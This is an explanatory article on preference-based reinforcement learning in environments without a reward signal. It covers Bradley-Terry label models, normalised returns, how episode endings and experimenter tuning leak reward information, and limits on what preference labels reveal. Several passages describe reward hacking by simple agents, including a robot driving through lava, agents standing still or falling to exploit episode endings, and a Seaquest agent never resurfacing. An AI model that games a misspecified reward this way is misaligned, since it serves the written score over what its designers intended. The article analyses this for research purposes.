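# Learning from preference feedback in environments without reward signals

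## Reward, preferences and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. The reward is a number that the environment normally supplies, such as the score in a video game or the distance a simulated robot has moved. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the environment supplies no reward. Instead, a teacher, who may be a person or a program, picks the better of two pieces of the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns from a series of these choices. The approach is best known for its use in training language models, but researchers first developed it on small control problems, simulated robots and video games.

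### The learning loop

Suppose a simulated two-legged robot has to learn to walk. At each short time step, the robot receives an observation (the angles and speeds of its joints and the height of its body) and sends back an action, the torque to apply at each joint. The simulator then computes the physics and returns a new observation and a reward. In this example, the reward is the distance the robot moved forward during that step, since *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues) mentions the distance covered by a robot learning to walk as a number that the environment generates naturally.

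The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network. At the start its outputs are nearly random, so the robot twitches and falls over, but some of the twitches happen to move it forward. The learning algorithm makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely, runs the robot again, and repeats, often over millions of steps.

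The algorithm's target is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, where an episode is one run from a starting position to an end point. Later rewards often count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the walker's return is the distance it covers in the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a metre gained a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a metre gained now. Summing over the episode affects what the robot learns, because a lunge that gains half a metre but ends in a fall brings a large reward for one step and a poor return.

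### Two jobs for one number

The walker's reward has two uses. During training, it drives the changes to the policy. After training, the experimenter runs the finished policy for a number of episodes and reports the average return as the agent's score. Many experiments use the same function for both purposes, but a researcher can withhold the reward from the agent and still use it for scoring. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli trained their agent from comparisons alone and used the reward only to evaluate the result.

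In ordinary practice, designers also separate the two jobs, though less cleanly. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, point out that the measure that matches a task exactly is often sparse, for instance 1 for success and 0 for anything else. An agent that almost never succeeds learns very little from such a measure. Designers therefore train the agent on a denser substitute that gives points for partial progress, and judge it by the sparse measure. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, make this separation a design principle. They treat the choice of the agent's internal reward as a separate optimisation problem, judged by how well the agent meets the designer's goals,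 and argue that a well-chosen internal reward can improve the performance of an agent with limited abilities.

The term "true reward" refers to the function that defines success in a task, whatever the agent happens to train on.

### Why a reward may be missing

Often nobody can write down the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise a scrambled egg, but it is unclear how a reward function should compute "scrambled" from the robot's sensor readings. The same problem arises with the walker when the goal changes from covering ground to walking with a natural gait. Swarm robotics adds another difficulty, because the designer wants a certain behaviour from the swarm as a whole, which leaves open what reward each robot should get. This difficulty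 motivated *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012).

In other cases people can rank the outcomes but have no good way to attach numbers to them. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that in robot soccer a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much. Another of their examples is a simulation of chemotherapy in which earlier researchers had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. That reward function needed four thresholds and eight utility scores, and its designers noted that these choices strongly influenced the results. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the numbers with comparisons. A treatment that the patient survives ranks above one under which the patient dies. Between two treatments that the patient survives, one is better if it does at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and strictly better on one of them.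 If each treatment is better on one measure, the method leaves the pair unranked.

A reward function may also exist but be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a pot of gold and keep to dirt paths where it can. Alice does not think of lava, so her reward function leaves it out, and the robot drives through the lava. Behaviour that scores high on the written reward but badly on what the designer wanted is usually called reward hacking.

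Such mistakes seem to be common even among specialists. Booth and colleagues asked 30 expert practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world, where the agent has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The experts chose the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings. In 53% of cases, the best possible policy under the expert's reward function differed significantly from what the expert intended. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the experts' tendency to rate how good each action was in its situation, whereas the algorithm adds the ratings up. Suppose a designer gives the walker one point for every time step it stays upright and ten points for every metre it moves forward. Each reward seems reasonable on its own. But a robot that stands still for a thousand time steps collects a thousand points, as many as it would get from the forward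 bonus for walking a hundred metres. If walking carries a risk of falling, standing still may well be the better policy.

### What can take its place

Two other kinds of information can replace the missing reward. A preference label records which of two clips of behaviour a teacher thinks is better, or that the teacher rates them equally. A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing the task. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrations directly, while inverse reinforcement learning uses them to infer a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on that function.

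Labelling clips requires a teacher to recognise good behaviour, whereas demonstrating requires the teacher to produce it. With the walker, almost anyone can watch two short clips and say which robot walks better, but hardly anyone could supply the right torque for every joint many times a second. Wilson and colleagues make this point about complex robots in general, and Christiano and colleagues make it about robots with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag add in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* that teacher and robot usually differ in how they can move, so a human demonstration may contain movements that the robot cannot make. This problem does not arise when the robot generates the behaviour and the teacher only judges it.

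However, a demonstration contains far more information than a preference. It shows a good action at every step of a long sequence, while a choice between two clips yields at most one bit (slightly more if ties count). In *APRIL*, an early measurement of this difference, Akrour and colleagues compared their preference learner with inverse reinforcement learning on two small problems: the simulated cancer treatment and the "mountain car", an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Inverse reinforcement learning started from an expert's run and found the best policy at its second attempt on the cancer problem and after seven attempts on average with the car. The preference learner saw no expert run and received only one judgement per attempt, which was whether the new behaviour beat the best one so far. It caught up after about 15 attempts on both problems.

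Fifteen judgements is strikingly few for a method that does without an expert. However, a fixed rule made the judgements in place of a person, and both problems are tiny by current standards. Akrour and colleagues also attribute the slower result of inverse reinforcement learning on the car problem partly to the lack of the expert-designed descriptions of the situation that the method normally relies on. The comparison still suggests that recognising good behaviour can be enough, at least where a random search finds improvements fairly often.

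### From mazes to language models

Work on learning from preferences took shape in 2011 and 2012. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour and colleagues, 2011) reported experiments on a robot in a maze and on two robots exploring together. In the maze, the robot showed one policy after another to a simulated expert, who ranked each against the earlier ones. The robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations, while a version that searched with the expert's rankings directly, without learning to predict them, needed 140. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues used short clips instead of whole runs on four standard control problems, including balancing a pole and riding a bicycle. The same year, Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework in which some pairs of behaviours can be incomparable. A program provided the preferences in all of this work.

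In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots as tasks and collecting labels from both people and a program. Developers of language models later adopted the method. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, a second network learns to predict such choices, and its predictions are used as the reward to train the model. By 2022 this had become a standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

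### Measuring how close an agent comes

A return of 40 metres means little until one knows what a well-trained walker can do. Researchers therefore often report a normalised return, which sets an agent's score against the score of an agent trained on the true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning whose tasks include a simulated walker, use a plain ratio:

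$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return after training on preferences}}{\text{average return after training on the true reward}}$$

If a robot trained on the true reward covers 50 metres per episode and one trained on preferences covers 40, the normalised return is 40/50, or 0.80.

Other papers first subtract the score of a policy that acts at random, from the top and the bottom of the fraction alike. An agent that has learned nothing then scores about 0, and one that matches training on the true reward scores 1. If a random policy tumbles forward 5 metres, the walker's result becomes (40 − 5)/(50 − 5), or 0.78, which hardly differs from the plain ratio. The choice matters much more when random behaviour already earns a lot:

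| Random policy's return | Return after preferences | Return after true reward | Plain ratio | Random score subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| −1000 | −200 | −100 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

In the second row, an agent that had learned nothing would still score 0.60 on the plain ratio. The third row is a mountain-car-type task, where each step costs one point until the car is out of the valley. The preference-trained agent takes twice as long as the agent it is compared with, but the plain ratio makes it look twice as good. The plain ratio is reliable only when returns are positive and a random policy scores near zero. Figures from papers that use different conventions can't be compared without conversion.

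Either version can exceed 1, because the denominator is what one algorithm achieved with the true reward, which may be less than the best possible. A badly tuned baseline lowers the denominator and so inflates the ratio. Lee and colleagues guard against one source of unfairness by giving the agents trained on the true reward the same preliminary exploration phase as the agents trained on preferences.

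Computing a normalised return also requires a true reward, but the aim, as *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) words it, is to find a near-optimal policy from preference feedback alone. Christiano and colleagues judge success in two ways. Where the true reward is known, the agent should score nearly as high as if it had trained on that reward. Where there is none, they can only state the goal in words and ask a person how well the behaviour fulfils it, and they note that their method would be of practical use in this second case. Precise measurement is therefore available mainly on tasks where preferences aren't needed, which makes it hard to know how close an agent without a reward from the environment can come to what it would have learned with one.

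## What it means for an environment to have no reward signal

The phrase "no reward" covers three situations. One is the masked benchmark, where the task has a known reward function but the experimenter hides it from the agent, as Wilson and colleagues did.

In other tasks, only a teacher's judgement defines success. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by comparing clips of its movements. They had no reward function for a backflip, but could tell by watching whether the robot had done one.

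Some tasks also have no agreed measure of performance. Two people can disagree about which of two robots walks more gracefully without either being wrong, and there may be no single ranking for the labels to approximate. How an agent is judged then depends on whom the researcher asks.

Most of the precise figures on preference learning come from masked benchmarks, so it matters whether the mask really hides the task.

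### Sparse rewards, curiosity and reward-free exploration

A sparse reward is still a reward signal. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of small diagnostic tasks for agents that learn from human data. In one task, Branching, the agent has to make ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, and the reward comes only at the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,024 episodes, but when it does, the environment supplies the reward without anyone having to judge what the agent did.

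A task can be both sparse and masked. Freire and colleagues also hid the reward in Branching and had a program compare clips. The preference learner did worse than agents that had demonstrations, because it had to reach the goal by chance several times before the program's labels could change its reward model much. Its returns improved when they made it act at random a tenth of the time while collecting clips.

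Curiosity replaces the missing reward with one that the agent computes for itself. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the agent tries to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its error:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ the action, $\phi$ a network that condenses an observation into a shorter list of numbers, and $f$ the agent's prediction of that list. The agent therefore seeks out situations that it can't yet predict. The formula doesn't refer to a task, and no teacher can change what it rewards. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction between its own method, which learns a reward from people, and methods that substitute a fixed internal objective.

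Even so, curiosity often produces good play. With one choice of $\phi$, the agent of Burda and colleagues outscored a random agent in 75% of 48 Atari games, although it received neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, each broken brick makes the pattern harder to predict, and losing resets the wall to a familiar state. In some games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than a random one. The successes suggest that the design of many games steers an agent towards points. In such games, beating a random policy is weak evidence that an agent has learned the task from its labels.

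In learning theory, "reward-free exploration" means that the agent receives its reward function only after exploring. In the first phase of the setup in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), the agent explores without any reward. In the second, it receives a complete reward function and has to compute a nearly optimal policy from the data it has already gathered. Preparing for every possible reward function requires more episodes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a tolerated shortfall of $\epsilon$, an agent that knows its reward from the start needs on the order of $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The reward-free agent needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$, which is $S$ times as many.

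In preference learning, nobody ever supplies the reward function, but preference learning can still be combined with exploration that uses no reward. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that records behaviour without a reward, asks people to compare pairs of recordings, estimates a reward from their answers and only then trains a policy. The same recordings can serve many tasks, provided each task's reward is a weighted sum of the same chosen features.

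### How the end of an episode reveals the task

Many simulated walking tasks end the episode when the robot falls. Suppose an experimenter hides the true reward and gives the walker the same reward $c$ at every step, whatever it does. If the episode lasts $T$ steps, the return is

$$G = c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are as follows:

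| Behaviour | Return at +1 per step | Return at −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Falls at step 5, episode ends | 4.9 | −4.9 |
| Falls at step 50, episode ends | 39.5 | −39.5 |
| Stands for all 1,000 steps | 100.0 | −100.0 |
| Falls at step 50, episode runs on to step 1,000 | 100.0 | −100.0 |

At +1 per step, the walker earns more the longer it stays up, so it learns to stand. At −1 per step, it learns to fall as soon as it can. Neither reward contains any information about walking, so the difference between standing and falling comes from the episode ending at a fall. The learning algorithm counts everything after the ending as zero, which means that a fall forfeits further rewards in the first case and avoids further penalties in the second. In the last row, the episode continues after the fall, and the constant reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one behaviour to another.

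Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) observed the effect in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the form of imitation learning they studied, a classifier learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent gets a higher reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. As a check, they replaced the classifier with one that gave the same output for everything, so the agent received a constant reward of about 0.69 per step and saw no demonstrations. It still scored around 1,000, a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent that had copied the demonstrations directly.

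According to *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), the standard Hopper reward includes a bonus for staying up that adds up to 1,000 over a full episode. The agent's score of about 1,000 is therefore roughly what the robot would get for standing still. The agent had probably learned to balance and little else, but on a chart of normalised returns it would appear to have learned a third of the task.

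In other tasks, the end of an episode reveals more about the goal. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, because the agent must keep hitting the ball to keep playing. The documentation of imitation, a library for imitation and preference learning, makes a similar point about two classic control problems, mountain car and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. An agent can solve either one by learning only the sign of the reward. A negative reward works in mountain car because the episode ends in success, while CartPole needs a positive reward because its episode ends in failure.

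A learned reward with the wrong sign can ruin an otherwise sound method. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm 600 human demonstrations of reaching for a block as quickly as possible. When the learned reward was always positive, the arm failed completely, because finishing the task would have stopped it from collecting more reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this "survival bias".

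Preference learners face the same problem. When two clips have the same length, adding 1 to the reward of every step raises both totals equally, so the labels don't show whether rewards are generally positive or negative. This doesn't matter when episodes have a fixed length, but when their length varies, the sign of the rewards can determine whether the agent tries to survive. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove a related result. If a learner assumes that preferences depend only on summed rewards, and episodes can differ in length, even unlimited labels don't guarantee a reward function with the right optimal policies.

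Two of the tasks in *DERAIL* isolate this effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until the episode ends after ten steps, or end it early by moving to a third state. The true reward is +1 everywhere in one task, so the agent should stay, and −1 everywhere in the other, so it should leave. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two matched the expert when the agent should stay and did worse than random when it should leave, and the third showed the opposite pattern. Someone comparing these programs on a single benchmark could easily think one has a better algorithm when the sign of its reward just happens to suit the task.

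The preference learner's results ranged from random to expert level on both tasks. All clips had the same length and hence the same total reward, so the learner got no information from the labels and kept whatever reward function its network started with.

Freire and colleagues did not count how many standard benchmarks a constant reward would solve. The known cases show that the leak can be large, but not how common it is. It is absent from tasks such as HalfCheetah, a running robot whose episodes always have the same length. (Constant rewards can also work on fixed datasets of recorded behaviour, for different reasons.)

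### Masking the endings and the displays

Among other precautions in their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from the robot tasks, so a robot that fell stayed in the episode. The true reward instead penalized leaving the permitted range of positions, but the agent never saw this penalty and had to learn from the labels that falling was bad.

In the Atari games, the learning algorithm did not receive the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game. The game still restarted, but the algorithm treated all play as one continuous episode. When a program gave the labels, it counted a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong. Human teachers received written instructions to treat a clip that shows the agent dying as definitely bad, and a clip that begins after the death as average play.

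Atari games also display the score on screen, so a reward model could learn to read the digits without learning anything about good play. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven games, as well as the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. The speedometer would have been especially useful to the agent because Enduro awards points at a rate proportional to the car's speed, as Ibarz and colleagues explain.

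The experimenters dropped the penalty for large torques in the robot tasks for a different reason. A person watching a clip can't see torques, so the labels could not have conveyed this part of the reward. Removing it changed the true reward to fit what a teacher can judge, so returns from these experiments aren't directly comparable with returns on the standard versions of the tasks.

Ibarz and colleagues treated scores, lives and game endings in the same way, but they accidentally blanked out the score slightly differently in the recorded demonstrations than on the agent's own screen. This mismatch cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

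The other complication came from the masking. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its air runs out. The agent never learned to resurface. In the ordinary game, running out of air eventually ends the episode, so the agent can earn no more reward. In the masked version, a new game begins at once and the agent receives only a small penalty. Ibarz and colleagues found that the extra time for shooting enemies outweighed this penalty.

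With labels and demonstrations, the agent scored about 500 points in Seaquest, while the same algorithm trained on the true reward scored 12,400. Part of the gap arose because the masked game favored a different strategy. Ibarz and colleagues also attribute part of it to the labels, which failed to convey how much more a full load of rescued divers is worth than a few more hits. Training both agents with the endings removed would give a cleaner comparison.

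Removing the endings can also make a task much harder. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* tested two learning algorithms on a humanoid, a two-legged walker and Hopper, using the true reward without the bonus for staying up. Both algorithms learned to move only when a fall ended the episode. Ending the episode helps partly because the agent wastes no time exploring what it can do on the ground. A poor result on a masked task may therefore reflect the loss of this benefit as well as the loss of the reward.

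### The leak through the researcher

An experimenter who hides the reward from the agent can still see it. They might use it to choose the learning algorithm's settings, such as the size of each update, or to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. If they keep the setting or checkpoint with the highest true return, the result depends on information that nobody would have in a task without a reward.

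Using the true reward to pick the best checkpoint can inflate the reported result. Suppose ten checkpoints of the walker each cover 40 metres on average, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The highest of the ten measurements will then be about 47.7 metres on average. If a walker trained on the true reward covers 50 metres, reporting the highest measurement raises the normalised return from 0.80 to 0.95 with no improvement in the policy. If the checkpoints do differ in quality, the chosen one is better, but the experimenter could not have known which one to choose without the true reward.

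*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), a study of two-armed robots, uses reward to select both training checkpoints and settings. For each combination of settings, it evaluates the policy at ten points in training and keeps the highest average reward. It then searches for the settings that maximize this value. The ranking may still be fair, since every algorithm got the same treatment, but the scores are probably higher than anyone could reach without access to a reward.

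The early preference experiments leaked less reward information in this way. Christiano and colleagues took their settings from ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only one, a bonus for varied actions in the robot tasks. But earlier researchers had used rewards to find those settings, so the agent still benefited from rewards indirectly. Ibarz and colleagues averaged their main results over three runs. However, they chose the most successful run when examining the reward models learned from the program's labels, so those models may look better than a typical one.

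Without a reward signal, the experimenter can't use the true reward to decide when to stop training. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) reports results both with and without this guide, and two of the competing methods gave highly variable results without it. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) calls this problem "blind model selection" and points out that a learned reward can be good for training but poor for choosing a checkpoint, because the classifier behind the reward keeps changing and scores from different stages of training aren't on the same scale. The paper proposes dividing the agent's score by the score that the same classifier gives the expert.

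When there is no true reward to tune on, experimenters can set aside some preference labels and tune for how accurately the reward model predicts them. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) compares this approach with tuning for the highest true return. The paper's new method held up better than the standard one when tuned for preference accuracy, which suggests that a ranking of methods tuned on the true reward may not carry over to tasks without one. Freire and colleagues avoided the issue by leaving most settings at their default values.

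### Current practice

Researchers can now use existing tools to keep reward information from leaking through episode endings and score displays. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes versions of standard robot tasks without informative endings or visible scores. By default, the imitation library stops with an error if a user tries to train a preference learner on episodes of varying length, though the user can turn this check off. Its documentation allows exceptions, such as when the ending is simple and the task is hard. For example, knowing that a robot has fallen over is little help in solving a Rubik's cube. According to the documentation, researchers who make an exception should still disclose the leak prominently. It also describes fixed-length episodes as "common, though unfortunately not ubiquitous" in work on reward learning.

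No automatic check catches reward information that leaks in through tuning or data. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows the procedure of Christiano and colleagues for fitting a reward model, but gathers the behaviour differently. Each algorithm first attempts the task with access to the true preferences or the true reward, and the experimenters save 500 recordings from the first million steps. They then draw 100,000 comparisons from these recordings, fit a reward model to them and run the algorithm again with that model.

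This is a reasonable way to test whether gains in learning speed persist when a model has to be learned from comparisons. But the recordings already contain behaviour that an agent found using the true reward signal. Without that signal, an agent would have to find such behaviour by itself, as in the Branching task, before any teacher could prefer it.

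## What a preference label tells the learner, and how many labels are needed

When the true reward is hidden and the leaks are closed, an agent has to learn its task from preference labels. To infer a reward function from them, it has to assume something about how the teacher's choices depend on the reward. That assumption affects how many labels the agent needs, and sometimes whether any number is enough.

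### From labels to a reward function

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each clip a score and makes the teacher more likely to choose the clip with the higher score. Ibarz and colleagues take the score $\hat R$ of a clip to be the sum of the rewards that their reward model predicts for its steps. The chance that the teacher prefers clip A to clip B is then

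$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to the Elo system, which ranks chess players on a similar scale.

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels. The measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair of clips is

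$$\text{loss} = -\mu_A \ln \hat P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \ln \hat P(B \succ A)$$

The label $(\mu_A, \mu_B)$ is (1, 0) if the teacher preferred A, (0, 1) if the teacher preferred B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Ibarz and colleagues discard pairs that the teacher can't compare.

Suppose the predicted rewards total 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. The predicted chance that the teacher chooses A is then 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the teacher chooses A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the teacher chooses B. The push on the two totals is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the label, so a choice of A pushes them apart with a strength of 0.27 and a choice of B pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. A tie also pushes them together, with a strength of 0.23, because its loss is lowest when the totals are equal.

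Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71. This makes little difference for a close pair like this one. But if A leads by 10 points, under the plain model the teacher has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of choosing B, and one slip produces a loss of 10. With the allowance, the chance of B never falls below 5%, so no single label can produce a loss above 3.

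### What labels leave open

Several reward functions can fit the same labels, even with unlimited labels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible given different kinds of data.

Labels on clips of equal length cannot determine a constant added to the reward of every step, but comparisons between clips of different lengths would. In theory, a teacher could compare a single step with an empty clip, whose total reward is zero by definition. If the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model and prefers the step with probability $p$, the step's reward must be $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons, repeated without limit, determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. Ibarz and colleagues used only 25-step clips,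 so their labels could not determine the constant.

Preference labels also don't determine the scale of the reward unless the learner knows how noisy the teacher is. A teacher who prefers A 73% of the time may see a reward difference of 1 and choose with the noise that the formula assumes, or may see a difference of 2 and be half as sensitive to it. The scale doesn't change which policy is best, but Ibarz and colleagues found that it affects how stable training is. They therefore normalize the learned rewards every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, which also sets the added constant arbitrarily.

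If the teacher compares whole episodes instead of short clips, the labels don't show when in the episode the reward arrived. Potential shaping, for example, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over an episode, the added terms cancel until only the starting value is left. If that value is the same for every starting state, every return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of episodes and the best policy don't change. The shaping is then harmless for an agent that stays in the same environment.

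The loss of magnitudes is more serious. If a teacher never errs, a clip worth 11 always beats a clip worth 10, and so does a clip worth 100, so both comparisons produce the same label. A teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry model would choose the clip worth 11 only 73% of the time and the clip worth 100 practically always, so repeating the questions would show the difference. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such noisy comparisons carry more information about the reward than error-free ones, but they stress that this depends on unlimited data and on noise of exactly the assumed form.

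### When a ranking isn't enough

The lost magnitudes don't always matter. If the same actions always have the same result, an agent only has to find the best episode, and a complete ranking of episodes identifies it. When results depend on chance, the agent may have to decide whether a chance of a good outcome justifies the risk of a bad one, and a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another.

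Suppose a robot can choose between a safe option and a gamble. The gamble leads to the best outcome, worth 1, or the worst, worth 0, with equal probability. The safe option always leads to a middle outcome worth $b$. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the safe option is better if $b$ = 0.6 and the gamble is better if $b$ = 0.4. An error-free teacher ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so the robot can't learn which option is better from any number of labels comparing these outcomes.

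In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use this construction to prove that an error-free teacher can leave the best policy undetermined. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their proof, the middle outcome lies either two thirds or one third of the way from the worst outcome to the best.

The learner can distinguish the two cases if the teacher is noisy, but it needs many labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the middle outcome beats the worst one 65% of the time if $b$ = 0.6 and 60% of the time if $b$ = 0.4. To tell these frequencies apart with a 5% risk of error either way, the learner needs about 1,150 answers to the same question. A teacher that is more sensitive to differences in reward reduces this number, but only up to a point. In the table, the sensitivity is a factor that multiplies the difference in reward before it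 enters the formula.

| Teacher's sensitivity | Middle beats worst if b = 0.6 | Middle beats worst if b = 0.4 | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6% | 59.9% | about 1,150 |
| 3 | 85.8% | 76.9% | about 200 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 98.2% | about 400 |
| 20 | 99.9994% | 99.97% | about 9,000 |

A learner needs many labels to estimate how much better one option is than another if the teacher's sensitivity to the difference is low, because the labels are then mostly random. It also needs many if the sensitivity is high, because only the teacher's mistakes show the size of the difference, and they are rare.

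These calculations also assume that the learner knows the link function, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choosing. In the Bradley-Terry model this is the logistic function. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link function is unknown, the best policy can be undetermined even when the learner knows every choice frequency exactly. In their example, the best outcome beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. These figures fit a logistic link if the outcomes are worth 0.847, 0 and −1.386. They fit equally well if the outcomes are worth 0.2, 0 and −0.3 and the link rises in a straight line up to a difference of 0.3, then about half as steeply.

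Now let the robot choose between the middle outcome and a gamble on the other two. With the logistic link, the gamble pays if it leads to the best outcome more than 62% of the time. With the other link, 60% is enough. At 61%, the best choice therefore depends on a curve that the labels can't reveal. (The printed proof gives the gamble's odds the wrong way round, 39% for the best outcome, and with those odds the safe choice wins under both links. Swapping them repairs the argument.)

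In this example, a wrong choice loses only about 1% of the gap between the worst and best outcomes. The proof shows that the problem exists but gives little indication of how much an agent would typically lose.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) extends the point to language models, proving that no algorithm that uses only which-is-better labels can always select the most preferred model. A language model can't choose the questions it is asked, so the mix of questions plays the same role as the gamble. In the paper's example, one question is about a critical medical matter. A count of wins and losses doesn't show that a wrong answer to that question matters more than a clumsy answer to another.

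### When longer clips restore the magnitudes

In the robot's gamble, each comparison involves one outcome at a time. If a clip can contain several outcomes, their rewards add up, and even an error-free teacher's labels can reveal how large those rewards are.

Suppose one clip contains the best and worst outcomes, for a total of 1, and another contains the middle outcome twice, for a total of $2b$. The teacher prefers the second clip if $b$ is above 0.5 and the first if it is below. A single label on this pair therefore shows which side of 0.5 $b$ is on, which no number of labels comparing single outcomes could show.

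Longer clips allow finer measurements of $b$. With 25 outcomes per clip, a teacher can compare 25 middle outcomes with $k$ best and $25-k$ worst ones, and the teacher's preference shows whether $b$ is above $k/25$. A learner could locate $b$ to within 0.04 with five labels by halving the remaining range each time.

Skalse and colleagues give one environment where preference labels fully determine the relative sizes of the rewards and one where they don't. In the first, an agent has two actions, worth 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice also earns $1+\gamma$, because the second reward is discounted to $\gamma$. The teacher so reports a tie between two steps of that action and one step of the better one, which fixes the ratio of the rewards. In the second environment, the agent earns a reward on its first step and nothing after that. No clip contains two rewards, so any positive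 value for the reward fits the labels.

The trick also has practical limits. Wang and colleagues let the teacher compare only behaviour that the agent has produced, because people may struggle to judge artificial examples, so the agent would have to produce the right mixtures by itself. The teacher also has to judge a clip by its total, which people may not do. Finally, a single clip has to be long enough to contain a fair exchange. Clip length may partly explain why labels in Seaquest failed to convey the value of a full load of divers. To show that one rescue is worth dozens of hits, a clip would have to contain dozens of hits, but the clips lasted about 1.7 seconds.

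### Turning preferences back into rewards

If the learner knows the link function, it can apply the formula in reverse. A teacher who prefers A in 73 out of 100 repeats implies that A's total reward is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Wang and colleagues build a "preference-to-reward interface" on this idea. The interface sits between the teacher and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and supplies the rewards that the environment doesn't. It works as follows:

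1. Before training, the interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions. It also records one run of a random policy, which serves as a fixed reference.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of some behaviour, the interface looks up whether it has already scored that behaviour. If so, it returns the same number.
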